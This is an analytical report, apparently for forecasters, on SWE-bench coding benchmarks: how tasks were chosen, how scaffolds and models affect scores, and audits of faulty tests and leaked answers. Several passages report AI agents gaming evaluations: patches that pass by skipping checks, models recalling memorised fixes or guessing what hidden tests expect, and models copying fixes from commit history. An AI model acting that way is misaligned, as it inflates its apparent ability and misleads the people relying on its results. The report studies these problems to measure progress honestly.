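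The time estimates are rough. METR had engineers fix six of the tasks. Four were estimated to take under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain caution that six tasks are too few for strong conclusions and that METR did not specify how well the engineers knew the projects. Still, two of those four tasks exceeded the running forecast's one-hour limit. It is safer to define the forecast's small tasks by the developers' estimates, which exist for every task, than by actual fix times.

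Nearly half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, and more than 80% come from the five projects with the most tasks. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. All of this code is public, so models have probably seen much of it in training. OpenAI warned of this when it released the benchmark.

Django's dominance might matter less than it appears to. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, its success rate ranged from zero on two of the smaller projects to 16% on the requests library. Yet weighting all 12 projects equally would have changed its overall score only from 4.8% to about 4.7%. Later agents could have a larger advantage on Django, so a careful forecaster would check the scores for each project.

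### What a pass shows

A patch that passes has fixed the reported problem, at least in the cases the hidden tests cover, without breaking the behaviour checked in the same test files. This is stronger evidence than it might seem, because somebody wrote the tests for that specific fix.

Every SWE-bench task includes tests written for the fix, and research on security bugs shows how much such tests add. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University experiment with 112 bugs from 84 open-source projects. The newest Claude model tested stopped the program from crashing about 90% of the time, but its patches passed the tests that maintainers had written for the fix only about 61% of the time. One patch for the programming language PHP stopped a crash by rejecting any unusual input, including input that PHP is supposed to accept.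 It passed all of PHP's existing tests and failed only the new test for the fix.

The tests can be sparse, however. The median SWE-bench task has one test that must change from failing to passing and 51 that must keep passing. Because the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, it can miss damage elsewhere. Brand and Denain cite research in which some patches that had passed grading caused failures in the project's full test suite. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a similar benchmark for seven other programming languages, ran the full suite when selecting its tasks.

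The benchmark's tests don't check whether a patch duplicates existing code, updates the documentation, or includes a test of its own. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that tests were not enough to judge a model's code, which they found was often less thorough, efficient or readable than a human's.

A correct patch can also fail a task. In the Northwestern experiment, an agent wrote a correct fix and added its own test, but the test clashed with the maintainers' test file, so the grader recorded a failure. Results also depend on the conditions of the experiment. Telling the agents how to build and test the software raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

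### A benchmark for the running forecast

The running forecast is about small, well-described issues in large open-source Python projects. HumanEval and APPS don't include projects or issues, so only the three versions of SWE-bench are relevant to the forecast.

| | Full SWE-bench | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,294 | 300 | 500 |
| Selection after the automatic checks | None | Limits on the issue and the size of the fix | Review by three developers |
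| Share estimated at up to an hour | 78% | Over 90% | 91% |

SWE-bench Verified matches the forecast best. Its reviewers removed vague issues, which the forecast also excludes. They also estimated how long each task would take, so a forecaster can set aside the 45 longer tasks and use the other 455. With that many tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points from sampling alone, so small differences between agents could be due to chance.

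The number of tasks behind a published score can also vary. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs the benchmark on only the 484 tasks it has validated on its computers.

A forecast about code unlike Django's would need a different benchmark. *Multi-SWE-bench* tested leading models from late 2024 and early 2025 and reports that success fell sharply when the reference patch exceeded 600 tokens or changed more than one file. Snowflake, a data company whose code is mostly Java and C++, built its own benchmark from 65 pull requests that its engineers had merged. Its *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* reports that agents passed 80% of trials on changes in Java alone but 55% on changes that involved both languages.

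SWE-bench Verified was a good choice in December 2024, but it no longer is. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because of faulty tests and leaked answers (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026) and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, 2026).

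## Benchmark scores from 2021 to the end of 2024

SWE-bench Verified fits the running forecast best, but on 31 December 2024 it was less than five months old. Most of the scores available by then came from other task sets, and from systems given different numbers of attempts and amounts of help. A trend is only meaningful if the scores measure the same thing at different dates, so a forecaster had to group comparable scores before extrapolating from them.

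### HumanEval nears its ceiling

In July 2021 the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval's short Python problems with one attempt each, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023). By late 2023 the best open model in the survey, Phind-CodeLlama-34B-v2, solved 73.8%. Yang and colleagues cite 78.3% for GPT-4, and they reported in May 2024 that the top method had reached 94.4%, which left about nine of the 164 problems unsolved.

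Comparing scores based on different numbers of attempts would hide this rise. The 2021 Codex model solved 72.3% of problems with 100 attempts at each, almost the same share as the best open model solved two years later with one attempt.

HumanEval scores had little room to rise after mid-2024, but forecasters could still learn from them that a benchmark can go from less than a third solved to almost fully solved in three years.

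### SWE-bench from Claude 2 to o3

The first SWE-bench scores appeared in October 2023. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues when a search program chose the files it saw, and 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human fix had edited. The lower figure is the relevant one for the running forecast, because a new issue does not come with a list of files to change. Claude 2's score fell to 1.87% and then 1.22% in the two other search settings, where the search program supplied progressively more code.

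In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched the agent Devin with a score of 13.86%, which Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* compared with both of Claude 2's scores. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin resolved 79 of 570 issues, a random quarter of the benchmark. It received each issue and the code, found the files itself, and had up to 45 minutes per task.

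One of those runs shows why letting a model use tools in a loop helped so much. The issue, from scikit-learn, suggested a fix that used a variable before defining it. Devin copied the suggestion, ran the tests, saw the error and corrected its edit. Claude 2 wrote its whole patch in one go, so it could not have recovered from the same mistake.

Cognition also showed Devin the normally hidden tests on 100 tasks, and its success rate rose to 23%. This score measures a different exercise, in which the agent writes code to pass a test that a person has already written.

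SWE-agent followed Devin within weeks, scoring 12.47% on the full benchmark. Commercial agents then took the top places on the leaderboard. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reported that its Amazon Q Developer agent had improved from 13.82% in May to 19.75% on the full set, and from 25.6% to 38.8% on Verified. In August the start-up Cosine reported that its agent, Genie, had scored 30.1% on the full set and 50.7% on Lite. According to *Agentic Coding Strides Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the official leaderboard omits Genie's scores because Cosine would not document how the agent worked.

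In October Anthropic reported that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on Verified, where the previous best was 45%. *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* (Neubig and Wang) reported 53% for an open-source agent using the same model. In December Amazon (2024) announced that its agent led the Verified leaderboard, and Epoch AI gives the agent's score as 55.0%. Around the same time, the start-up CodeStory reported reaching 62.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by using much more computation on each task.

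OpenAI then announced o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It scored 71.7% on Verified but was not yet available to the public.

| Date | System | Task set | Attempts | Help | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2021 | Codex, largest model | HumanEval | 1 | None | 28.8% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | HumanEval | 1 | None | 78.3% |
| May 2024 | Top method | HumanEval | Not stated | Not stated | 94.4% |
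| Oct 2023 | Claude 2 with file search | Full | 1 | None | 1.96% |
| Oct 2023 | Claude 2 | Full | 1 | Files to edit | 4.8% |
| Mar 2024 | Devin | 570 from full | 1 | None | 13.86% |
| Mar 2024 | Devin | 100 from full | 1 | Hidden tests | 23% |
| Mar 2024 | SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo | Full | 1 | None | 12.47% |
| Mar 2024 | SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo | Lite | 1 | None | 18.0% |
| Aug 2024 | Amazon Q Developer | Full | Not stated | None stated | 19.75% |
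| Aug 2024 | Amazon Q Developer | Verified | Not stated | None stated | 38.8% |
| Aug 2024 | Genie | Full | Not stated | None stated | 30.1% |
| Autumn 2024 | Agentless, GPT-4o | Lite | 1, chosen from 40 | None | 32.0% |
| Autumn 2024 | Agentless, GPT-4o | Verified | 1, chosen from 40 | None | 38.8% |
| Oct 2024 | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's scaffold | Verified | 1 | None | 49% |
| Late 2024 | OpenHands, new Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Verified | 1 | None | 53% |
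| Dec 2024 | Amazon Q Developer | Verified | Not stated | None stated | 55.0% |
| Dec 2024 | o3 (unreleased) | Verified | Not stated | None stated | 71.7% |

### SWE-agent: better tools for the model

By the end of 2024, SWE-agent and Agentless were the two best-documented scaffolds, and they improved scores in nearly opposite ways.

SWE-agent is based on the observation that the Linux command line suits people better than language models. Its commands have dozens of options, a search can return thousands of lines, and an edit produces no confirmation. GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of SWE-bench Lite with the command line alone and 18.0% with SWE-agent's tools.

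The scaffold's search command returns at most 50 matches and prompts the agent to narrow its query if there are more. Its file viewer displays 100 lines at a time. Its editing command replaces a range of lines and immediately displays the result. If an edit would break the syntax, the command discards it and explains the error. The scaffold also shortens the agent's history by collapsing all but the last five outputs to one line each.

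Yang and colleagues changed these features one at a time to see which mattered. On Lite, the score fell from 18.0% to 15.0% without the syntax check, to 15.0% with the full history, and to 12.7% when the viewer displayed whole files. With a search tool that showed matches one by one, as many code editors do, the score was 12.0%, lower than with no special search tool (15.7%). The agent tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget or room in its context window.

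A difference of three percentage points on Lite is only nine tasks. But six repeat runs of the standard version all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so chance variation between runs probably does not explain the larger drops.

The researchers developed SWE-agent's interface for GPT-4 Turbo, and it may have suited that model best. Claude 3 Opus did better than GPT-4 Turbo when each wrote a patch in one go (3.8% against 1.3% on the full set), but worse inside SWE-agent (10.5% against 12.5%). A ranking of models from one scaffold may therefore not hold in another.

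### Agentless: fixed steps instead of choices

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the model needed to choose its own actions. Their system, first published in July 2024 and improved that autumn, takes every issue through the same three stages.

1. **Locate.** The model reads the issue and a list of the project's files, and names the ones most likely to need changes. A second search adds files whose text resembles the issue. The model then sees only the names of the functions and classes in those files, picks the relevant ones, reads their code and chooses the lines to edit. It makes this last choice four times, which produces four sets of locations.
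2. **Repair.** For each set, the model writes ten short edits, each consisting of a piece of existing code and its replacement. This gives 40 candidate patches.
3. **Select.** The system runs the project's existing tests on the candidates and keeps those that break the least. It then runs a test that the model has written to reproduce the bug. Among the patches that remain, it submits the one that occurs most often, ignoring differences in spacing and comments.

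The first stage narrows the code from about 3,400 lines to around 200. The files it chose included all those in the human fix 82% of the time, but each final set of lines covered the human edits only about half the time. A bug can sometimes be fixed in a different place from the human edits, so these rates do not strictly limit the score.

The third stage solves surprisingly many extra tasks, given how unreliable the model's tests are. The system wrote a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 Lite tasks, but the human fix passed only 94 of those tests. Choosing the most common patch without any tests solved 77 tasks. Adding the project's existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the model's own tests raised it to 96, or 32.0%. Bad tests do limited damage because the system ignores the new test if no candidate patch passes it.

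Using the same model, GPT-4o, SWE-agent solved 18.3% of SWE-bench Lite at $2.53 per task, while Agentless, which follows fixed steps, solved 32.0% at $0.70. This is strong evidence that early agents chose their next steps poorly, but it does not show that fixed steps are better in general. Xia and colleagues found that commercial agents did better than Agentless on issues that gave no clue to where the bug was, where free exploration is most useful.

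In October, Anthropic took the opposite approach and left almost every decision to the model. Its scaffold had a short prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and a run ended when the model decided it was finished or reached its context limit. Many successful runs took hundreds of turns, whereas SWE-agent's successful runs with GPT-4 Turbo had typically taken 12. Yang and colleagues had suspected that a larger budget would add little, but a stronger model could evidently make use of the extra turns.

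### Why the raw scores do not form one line

Mixing task sets causes the largest distortion. Amazon's agent scored 19.75% on the full set and 38.8% on Verified, so Anthropic's 49% on Verified in October 2024 was a gain of about 10 points on the same set. Comparing that 49% with the best full-set score of early August, about 20%, would make the gain appear to be 29 points in under three months.

Scores can be roughly converted between the sets by comparing systems that ran on two of them. SWE-agent with GPT-4 scored 12.5% on the full set and 22.4% on Verified. Amazon's agent scored 13.8% and 25.6% in one version and 19.75% and 38.8% in the other, and an early version of Agentless with GPT-4o scored 16% and 33.2%. Verified scores were therefore 1.8 to 2.1 times the full-set scores. They were about 1.2 times the Lite scores for Agentless, 1.3 times for OpenHands and 1.5 times for SWE-agent with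 Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These ratios are reasonable for full-set scores between about 12% and 20%, where the data lie. Genie's 30.1% is outside that range. The ratios cannot hold for all scores, since doubling a full-set score above 50% would give more than 100%.

Devin's score comes from a sample of 570 tasks, which adds a second source of error. Its score on the whole benchmark could easily be 2.5 points higher or lower than 13.86%. SWE-agent's 12.47% is within that margin, so the published scores do not show which was better. Converting Devin's score to Verified gives 25% to 29%, or about 20% to 34% with the sampling error included.

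Repeated attempts can matter even more. SWE-agent solved an average of 17.9% of Lite in one run, but in six runs it solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. Under the running forecast's rules, the 17.9% should be compared with Agentless's 32.0%. Agentless chose one patch for each task without seeing the hidden tests, whereas picking out the successes from SWE-agent's six runs would require those tests. The Agentless figure that corresponds to SWE-agent's 32.7% is 42.0%, which counts a task as solved if any of its 40 candidate patches passed.

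Scores for nominally the same system can also vary with its settings. OpenAI measured 33.2% on Verified for GPT-4o in Agentless, and Xia and colleagues later reported 38.8%. OpenAI had used a single run with default or documented settings, and Agentless had improved in between. A forecaster can't infer much from a difference of a few points between two developers' reports.

### A comparable series

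The following procedure removes most of these problems:

1. Choose one task set and use scores on all of it. For the running forecast this is Verified.
2. Keep only results in which the system submitted one patch per task, without the hidden tests or a list of files to edit.
3. Date each score by when the system appeared. SWE-agent came out before Verified existed, so its date is March 2024 even though its Verified score is from later.
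4. Keep systems that the public could use, and record announced but unreleased ones separately.
5. Convert a score from another set only if no direct score exists, and mark it as an estimate.

Applied to the record, this gives:

| Date | System | Score on Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Claude 2 with file search | About 4% (estimate) |
| Mar 2024 | SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo | 22.4% |
| May 2024 | Amazon Q Developer | 25.6% |
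| Aug 2024 | Amazon Q Developer, updated | 38.8% |
| Oct 2024 | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's scaffold | 49% |
| Late 2024 | OpenHands, new Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% |
| Dec 2024 | Amazon Q Developer, updated again | 55.0% |

The running forecast uses the six measured scores, from 22.4% in March 2024 to 55.0% in December. It leaves out the estimate for Claude 2, which applies a conversion rate far outside the range where anyone had checked it.

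Readers have to rely partly on trust that systems followed the second rule. Xia and colleagues point out that most closed commercial systems publish their patches but not the steps that led to them, so outsiders cannot check how Amazon's agent reached its answers. The series ends at 55.0%, the baseline that Epoch AI reports for a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. That end point is debatable, because CodeStory's 62.2% would also qualify if its system chose between attempts without the hidden tests. However, including it would mix progress in models and tools with the effect of a much larger budget for each task.

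o3's 71.7% stays outside the series because nobody outside OpenAI could yet run it on an issue of their own. It is still important evidence. The running forecast asks about the best public agent a year later, and a company that had already built such a model would probably release it, or something better, within that time.

### How much came from scaffolds and how much from models

Forecasters need to know how much of the rise came from better scaffolds and how much from better models, because the two might not keep improving at the same rate. The clearest evidence comes from tests that change one and hold the other fixed. OpenAI found that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with a simple file search to 28.3% with CodeR, a 2024 scaffold. *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports scores from 22% to 49% for three Anthropic models in the same scaffold.

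The table below puts the available Verified scores together. The two Sonnet columns are the original model from June 2024 and the October upgrade.

| Scaffold | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Sonnet, June | Sonnet, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 22.4% | 23.2% | – | 33.6% | – |
| Agentless | – | 38.8% | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's | – | – | 22% | 33% | 49% |
| OpenHands | – | – | – | – | 53% |

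The score rose by about 31 points between SWE-agent with GPT-4 and OpenHands with the October Sonnet. One way to divide this gain is to add up the gains from changing only the model. Replacing GPT-4 with the June Sonnet in SWE-agent added 11 points, and upgrading to the October Sonnet in Anthropic's scaffold added another 16. Adding these is reasonable because the June Sonnet scored almost the same in both scaffolds. By this count, models account for 27 points and scaffolds for only 3 or 4.

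Counting the gains from scaffolds first gives a different split. Agentless scored almost 16 points higher than SWE-agent when both used GPT-4o, which leaves only about 15 points for models. Neither split is wrong, because the two kinds of improvement overlap. Agentless's fixed steps and careful selection made up for weaknesses in GPT-4o that the October Sonnet had to a lesser degree. Models therefore account for somewhere between half and nine tenths of the gain from March 2024 on.

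The earlier jump came almost entirely from scaffolds. Running GPT-4 Turbo as an agent instead of prompting it once added 11 points on the full set, equivalent to about 20 points on Verified. Newer models gained little without an agent's tools. When writing a patch in one go, Claude 3 Opus scored 3.8%, compared with 2.0% for Claude 2. Counting from October 2023, scaffolds account for roughly 50% to 70% of the rise.

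A second reason to start the series in March 2024 is that the move from a single prompt to an agent could happen only once. A trend line that starts with Claude 2 would include the jump in scores from that move and project similar gains into 2025.

By late 2024 the remaining differences between good scaffolds were small. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), a comparison published on 31 December, found that OpenHands had kept Anthropic's prompt and added a system message, which gives the model general instructions before the task. The two scaffolds' scores differed by 4 points, or 20 tasks.

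In July 2025, mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python, scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified. The default ranking on the SWE-bench website now uses this scaffold for every model, which isolates differences between the models. In 2024, a forecaster had to piece those differences together from separate reports.

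## Correcting the scores for leaked answers and faulty tests

The running forecast starts from a pass rate of 55.0% on SWE-bench Verified. That figure is too high if the tests let some wrong patches through or if a model remembered a fix from its training data, and too low if the tests reject some correct patches. In December 2024 a forecaster had figures on wrong patches that passed, but little more than warnings about remembered fixes and rejected correct patches.

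### Wrong patches that pass

Incorrect patches also passed tests before language models were used to write them. GenProg, a bug-repair program, tried many edits to faulty software and kept any version that passed the tests. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues checked the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and found correct ones for only 2 of the bugs.

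For 37 of the 55 bugs, no reported patch produced the right output on the test inputs. Some of the tests checked only the program's exit code, which shows whether it stopped normally, and ignored its output. Of the 110 GenProg patches that did produce the right output, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, and it correctly fixed 3 of the bugs, one more than GenProg. When they reran GenProg with stronger tests that exposed its wrong patches, it found no replacements.

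People did not reliably spot these faulty patches either. In an earlier study, programmers answered maintenance questions about GenProg's patches as accurately as about human-written ones, and nothing in the results suggests that anyone noticed the patches were wrong.

GenProg could search for any patch that passed its tests, but an agent on SWE-bench can't see the hidden tests, so its wrong patches pass only when those tests happen to miss the mistake. The best count of such patches available in December 2024 came from *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), published that October. Three of the researchers separately compared patches that SWE-agent produced using GPT-4 against the human fixes.

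On the full benchmark they examined 251 passing patches. They judged 32 incorrect and 37 incomplete, and found that another 9 changed different files or functions from the human fix. In a further 82 cases, the issue or its discussion contained the solution. Excluding all of these leaves 91 patches and lowers the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. A small part of this drop comes from 35 of the 286 patches in the published score, which the researchers had already set aside because the logs did not confirm that every test had passed.

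The figures for SWE-bench Verified matter more to the running forecast. Aleithan and colleagues judged 25 of the agent's 112 passing patches there (22%) to be wrong, 14 of them incorrect and 11 incomplete. Excluding these 25 would cut the score from 22.4% to 17.4%, and excluding another 37 with a leaked solution lowers it to the 10.0% that the researchers report.

Some of these judgements may be too harsh. One Django issue asked for a way to go through an ordered set backwards. The researchers marked the agent's patch incorrect because it reversed only the keys of the dictionary that holds the set, while the human fix reversed the dictionary itself. But reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches probably do the same thing.

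In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) tested the passing patches of three stronger agents against each project's whole test suite, not just the files that the benchmark's grader uses, and 7.8% of the patches failed. OpenHands's score fell from 53.0% to 49.2%, and the score of CodeStory's agent fell from 62.2% to 57.0%.

They then had a language model write tests that would pass on the human fix and fail on the agent's patch, or the reverse. In these tests, 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the human fix. A difference is not always a mistake, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They found 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points.

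One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, the algebra library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point raised an error that wrongly said its coordinates were imaginary. CodeStory's agent removed the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off, which also allowed points whose coordinates really were imaginary, while the human fix corrected the check itself.

*UTBoost* re-graded the leaderboard of 15 December 2024, which is almost exactly the one the forecaster would have had. It used GPT-4o to write extra tests and found that the original tests were insufficient for 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. In one task, from the charting library seaborn, a function had to handle missing data in two columns. The original test removed values from both columns at once. An IBM agent's patch passed that test but failed with an error when only one column had missing data.

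The same researchers repaired the software that reads test results. It had, for example, misread the names of Django tests that were split over two lines in the log. Together the two corrections exposed 169 wrong patches across the leaderboard. Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, level with an agent called devlo, and OpenHands fell from 53.0% to 51.8%.

By these estimates, the share of passing patches that are wrong is 22%, 11% or about 2.5%. *UTBoost* counts a patch as wrong only if one of the extra tests or the repaired software catches it, so its 2.5% is close to a minimum. The 11%, from Wang and colleagues, also covers damage elsewhere in the project but leaves out the many patches they could not judge. The 22% comes from people reading code written by an older agent. Readers can notice mistakes that no test covers, but they can also see mistakes that are not there. For the agents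 of late 2024, about 11% seems the most reasonable estimate, though the true figure could be well above it.

### Solutions written in the issue

Excluding patches because the issue contained the solution changes the score much more than excluding wrong patches, so a forecaster has to decide whether the first exclusion is justified. In one SymPy issue, the user had written out the exact code needed. Aleithan and colleagues argue that an agent that copies such code has not shown that it can solve problems.

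Brand and Denain disagree. They point out that people who report bugs often suggest a fix, and that many projects' bug report forms ask for one. The running forecast is about issues as maintainers receive them, so a suggested fix is part of the task. Using one can also take some work, as when Devin had to correct the code suggested in its scikit-learn issue.

The count of 37 may also be too high. It includes solutions that appeared in the discussion below the issue, but in a standard run the model receives only the issue text and the code. A forecaster should therefore leave these patches in the score. Benchmark issues might still contain suggested fixes more often than new issues do, but none of these studies measured that.

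### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's screening for Verified missed some tasks whose tests reject valid solutions. In June 2025 Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best agents on the leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 invalid because of an unclear issue or an overly strict test. If the same share of the remaining unsolved tasks is invalid, the error rate for the whole benchmark is about 6%. If the same share of the tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved is also invalid, the rate rises to 10%.

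The two researchers estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid, and say they were deliberately strict in order to find an upper limit. For instance, they counted one task as invalid because the issue described a problem with negative hours while the tests also checked negative minutes, though a good programmer might well have fixed both.

OpenAI found a higher rate in an audit published on 23 February 2026. It had run its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and picked out 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found that 59.4% of the tasks, or 82, had serious flaws:

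- In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow, and required details of the code that the issue did not mention.
- In 26 tasks the tests were too wide, and checked for behaviour that the issue did not ask for.
- The other 7 had various other problems.

One task from Pylint, a Python code checker, has tests that are too narrow. The task is to include type information in the program's diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the human author chose when writing the fix. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails at the import, before any checks run. SWE-bench's original filter for such tasks did not remove this one.

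The tests for one SymPy task are too broad. The original pull request fixed three separate bugs in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, and its tests cover all three, but the issue given to the model describes only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, 138 of the 500 (27.6%), and found 59.4% of them flawed. Those flawed tasks make up 0.594 × 27.6%, or about 16%, of the whole benchmark. If no agent could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%.

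### Fixes recalled from training

More than 94% of SWE-bench's issues predate the training cutoffs of the models that Aleithan and colleagues tested, so a forecaster in 2024 knew that contamination was possible, but estimating its effect on the scores was much harder.

Aleithan and colleagues tried to measure how much models remember by collecting 548 newer issues, from November 2023 to August 2024. AutoCodeRover, an agent using GPT-4o, correctly solved 3.8% of them, compared with a published score of 18.8% on the older tasks. But the new set has no Django issues, and nobody had screened it for unfair tests. The 3.8% also includes only patches the researchers judged correct, whereas the 18.8% includes every patch that passed the tests. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't give a usable estimate of how much models remember.

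Later collections of fresh issues have the same weakness. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that OpenHands solved 16% to 20% of tasks, depending on the model, in SWE-bench-Live, a regularly updated set. Agents score far higher on Verified, but it contains only tasks that people had checked for clarity and fairness. Brand and Denain also mention a small sample from another version of SWE-bench in which a model did better on issues from after its training.

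OpenAI's 2026 audit has direct evidence that models remember. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over 15 turns per task, trying different prompts to draw out details that the prompt did not contain. All three could recite at least some fixes:

- GPT-5.2 received the task's number and a fragment of a Django issue. It named the right file and function and produced the exact condition that the human fix had added.
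- Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's number. It returned details of the issue, the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change.

These are selected examples, and OpenAI did not publish how often the questioning worked. Reciting a fix on request doesn't prove that a model uses it while working, but another of OpenAI's examples comes closer to showing such use. The hidden tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue never explicitly asks for. While solving the task, GPT-5.2 reasoned that the parameter may have been added around Django 4.1 and that the hidden tests would check new behaviour.

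In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on scores by disguising the projects. Their system rewords the issue, renames files and functions, reorders definitions and rewrites the code around the bug without changing what it does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The system translates the agent's commands and edits back into the original names, so the usual tests can grade the patch.

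On Verified, the disguise lowered the pass rates of four 2026 models by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered them more than any other single change. To check whether odd names make any code harder to work with, the researchers also disguised tasks that were newer than the models. The agents took more steps on these tasks too, but their pass rates did not fall.

This is good evidence that familiarity raises the scores, but some of that advantage would remain on a new issue. A model fixing a new Django bug could still use its knowledge of where Django keeps its username checks, though not its memory of the fix for an old bug. Because the running forecast concerns large, well-known projects, only the benefit of remembering specific fixes should be removed from the scores, but the experiment does not separate that from the benefit of knowing the project.

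### A score above the ceiling

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on Verified, averaged over five runs, which is above the 84% ceiling. The ceiling had looked plausible when OpenAI published its audit. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and two leading models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% and 80.6%.

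A model that scores 93.9% fails about 30 of the 500 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 82 that OpenAI called flawed, the model must have passed more than 50 of the 82. On Hacker News, a co-creator of SWE-bench called the benchmark saturated at 93.9%. A reader there noticed that the score conflicted with OpenAI's audit and asked whether the audited tasks were unrepresentative or the score was suspect.

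A flawed task is not always impossible. OpenAI described the 82 flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, but GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. A model can sometimes guess what an unfair test requires. The Pylint test that needs `get_annotation` also imports a function called `get_visibility`, so a model that follows the project's naming style might choose the right name. A thorough agent might also fix all three SymPy bugs after reading about only one.

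The reviewers may also have been too strict. Brand and Denain's estimate of 5% to 10% implies a ceiling of 90% to 95%, and 93.9% is within that range.

Anthropic also tested the more troubling explanation, memorisation. It used a Claude model to compare each patch with the human fix and estimate the probability that the model had memorised the fix, and it separately searched for copied comments. It then rescored the models without the suspicious tasks. At its main setting, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions, and the new model's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On Verified, that lead had been 13 points before filtering. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

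That conclusion is probably right about most of the lead, but the 93.9% score may still include memorised answers. When Anthropic put suspicious tasks back in, the older models' scores fell while the new model's stayed about the same. Anthropic says this is consistent with the new model having memorised some of the harder fixes. In one run, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then ended with a patch containing the exact helper functions from the human fix. The filter also checks for resemblance between patches, so it could miss an otherwise original patch that contains one remembered name, which may be enough to pass a narrow test.

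A score above the ceiling can therefore mean that the ceiling was too low, that the model guessed well or that it remembered the answer. Nobody has published how many of the 82 tasks each explanation accounts for. A reader on Hacker News sensibly suggested that a model that scores 90% is better than one that scores 40%, but that a gap between 90% and 93% is weak evidence of which is the better programmer.

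### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for Verified. Its tasks come from actively maintained projects and need larger changes across several files. When OpenAI questioned models about the tasks, it found less contamination than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark as well.

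An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Codex-based agents then investigated each one, with access to the project's code and tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% is between these figures. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and did not name a replacement.

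Some of the errors lower scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Other errors raise scores because the tests barely check the requested feature. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' review did so in 4.1%.

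Not counting tasks with weak tests, 23% to 25% of the benchmark's tasks have tests or instructions that work against a correct solution. If those tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 75% to 77%, again below the best reported score. There is evidence that models can also pass by copying the fix, which they can do without having seen the task in training. According to The Decoder, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models copied fixes from the project's commit history, the record of past changes stored with the code.

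The rise to 80.3% is too large for these flaws to explain fully, but it cannot be treated as a 57-point gain in ability. Two benchmarks in a row have failed, so forecasters have reason to check any new one before using it to extend a trend.

### The correction available in December 2024

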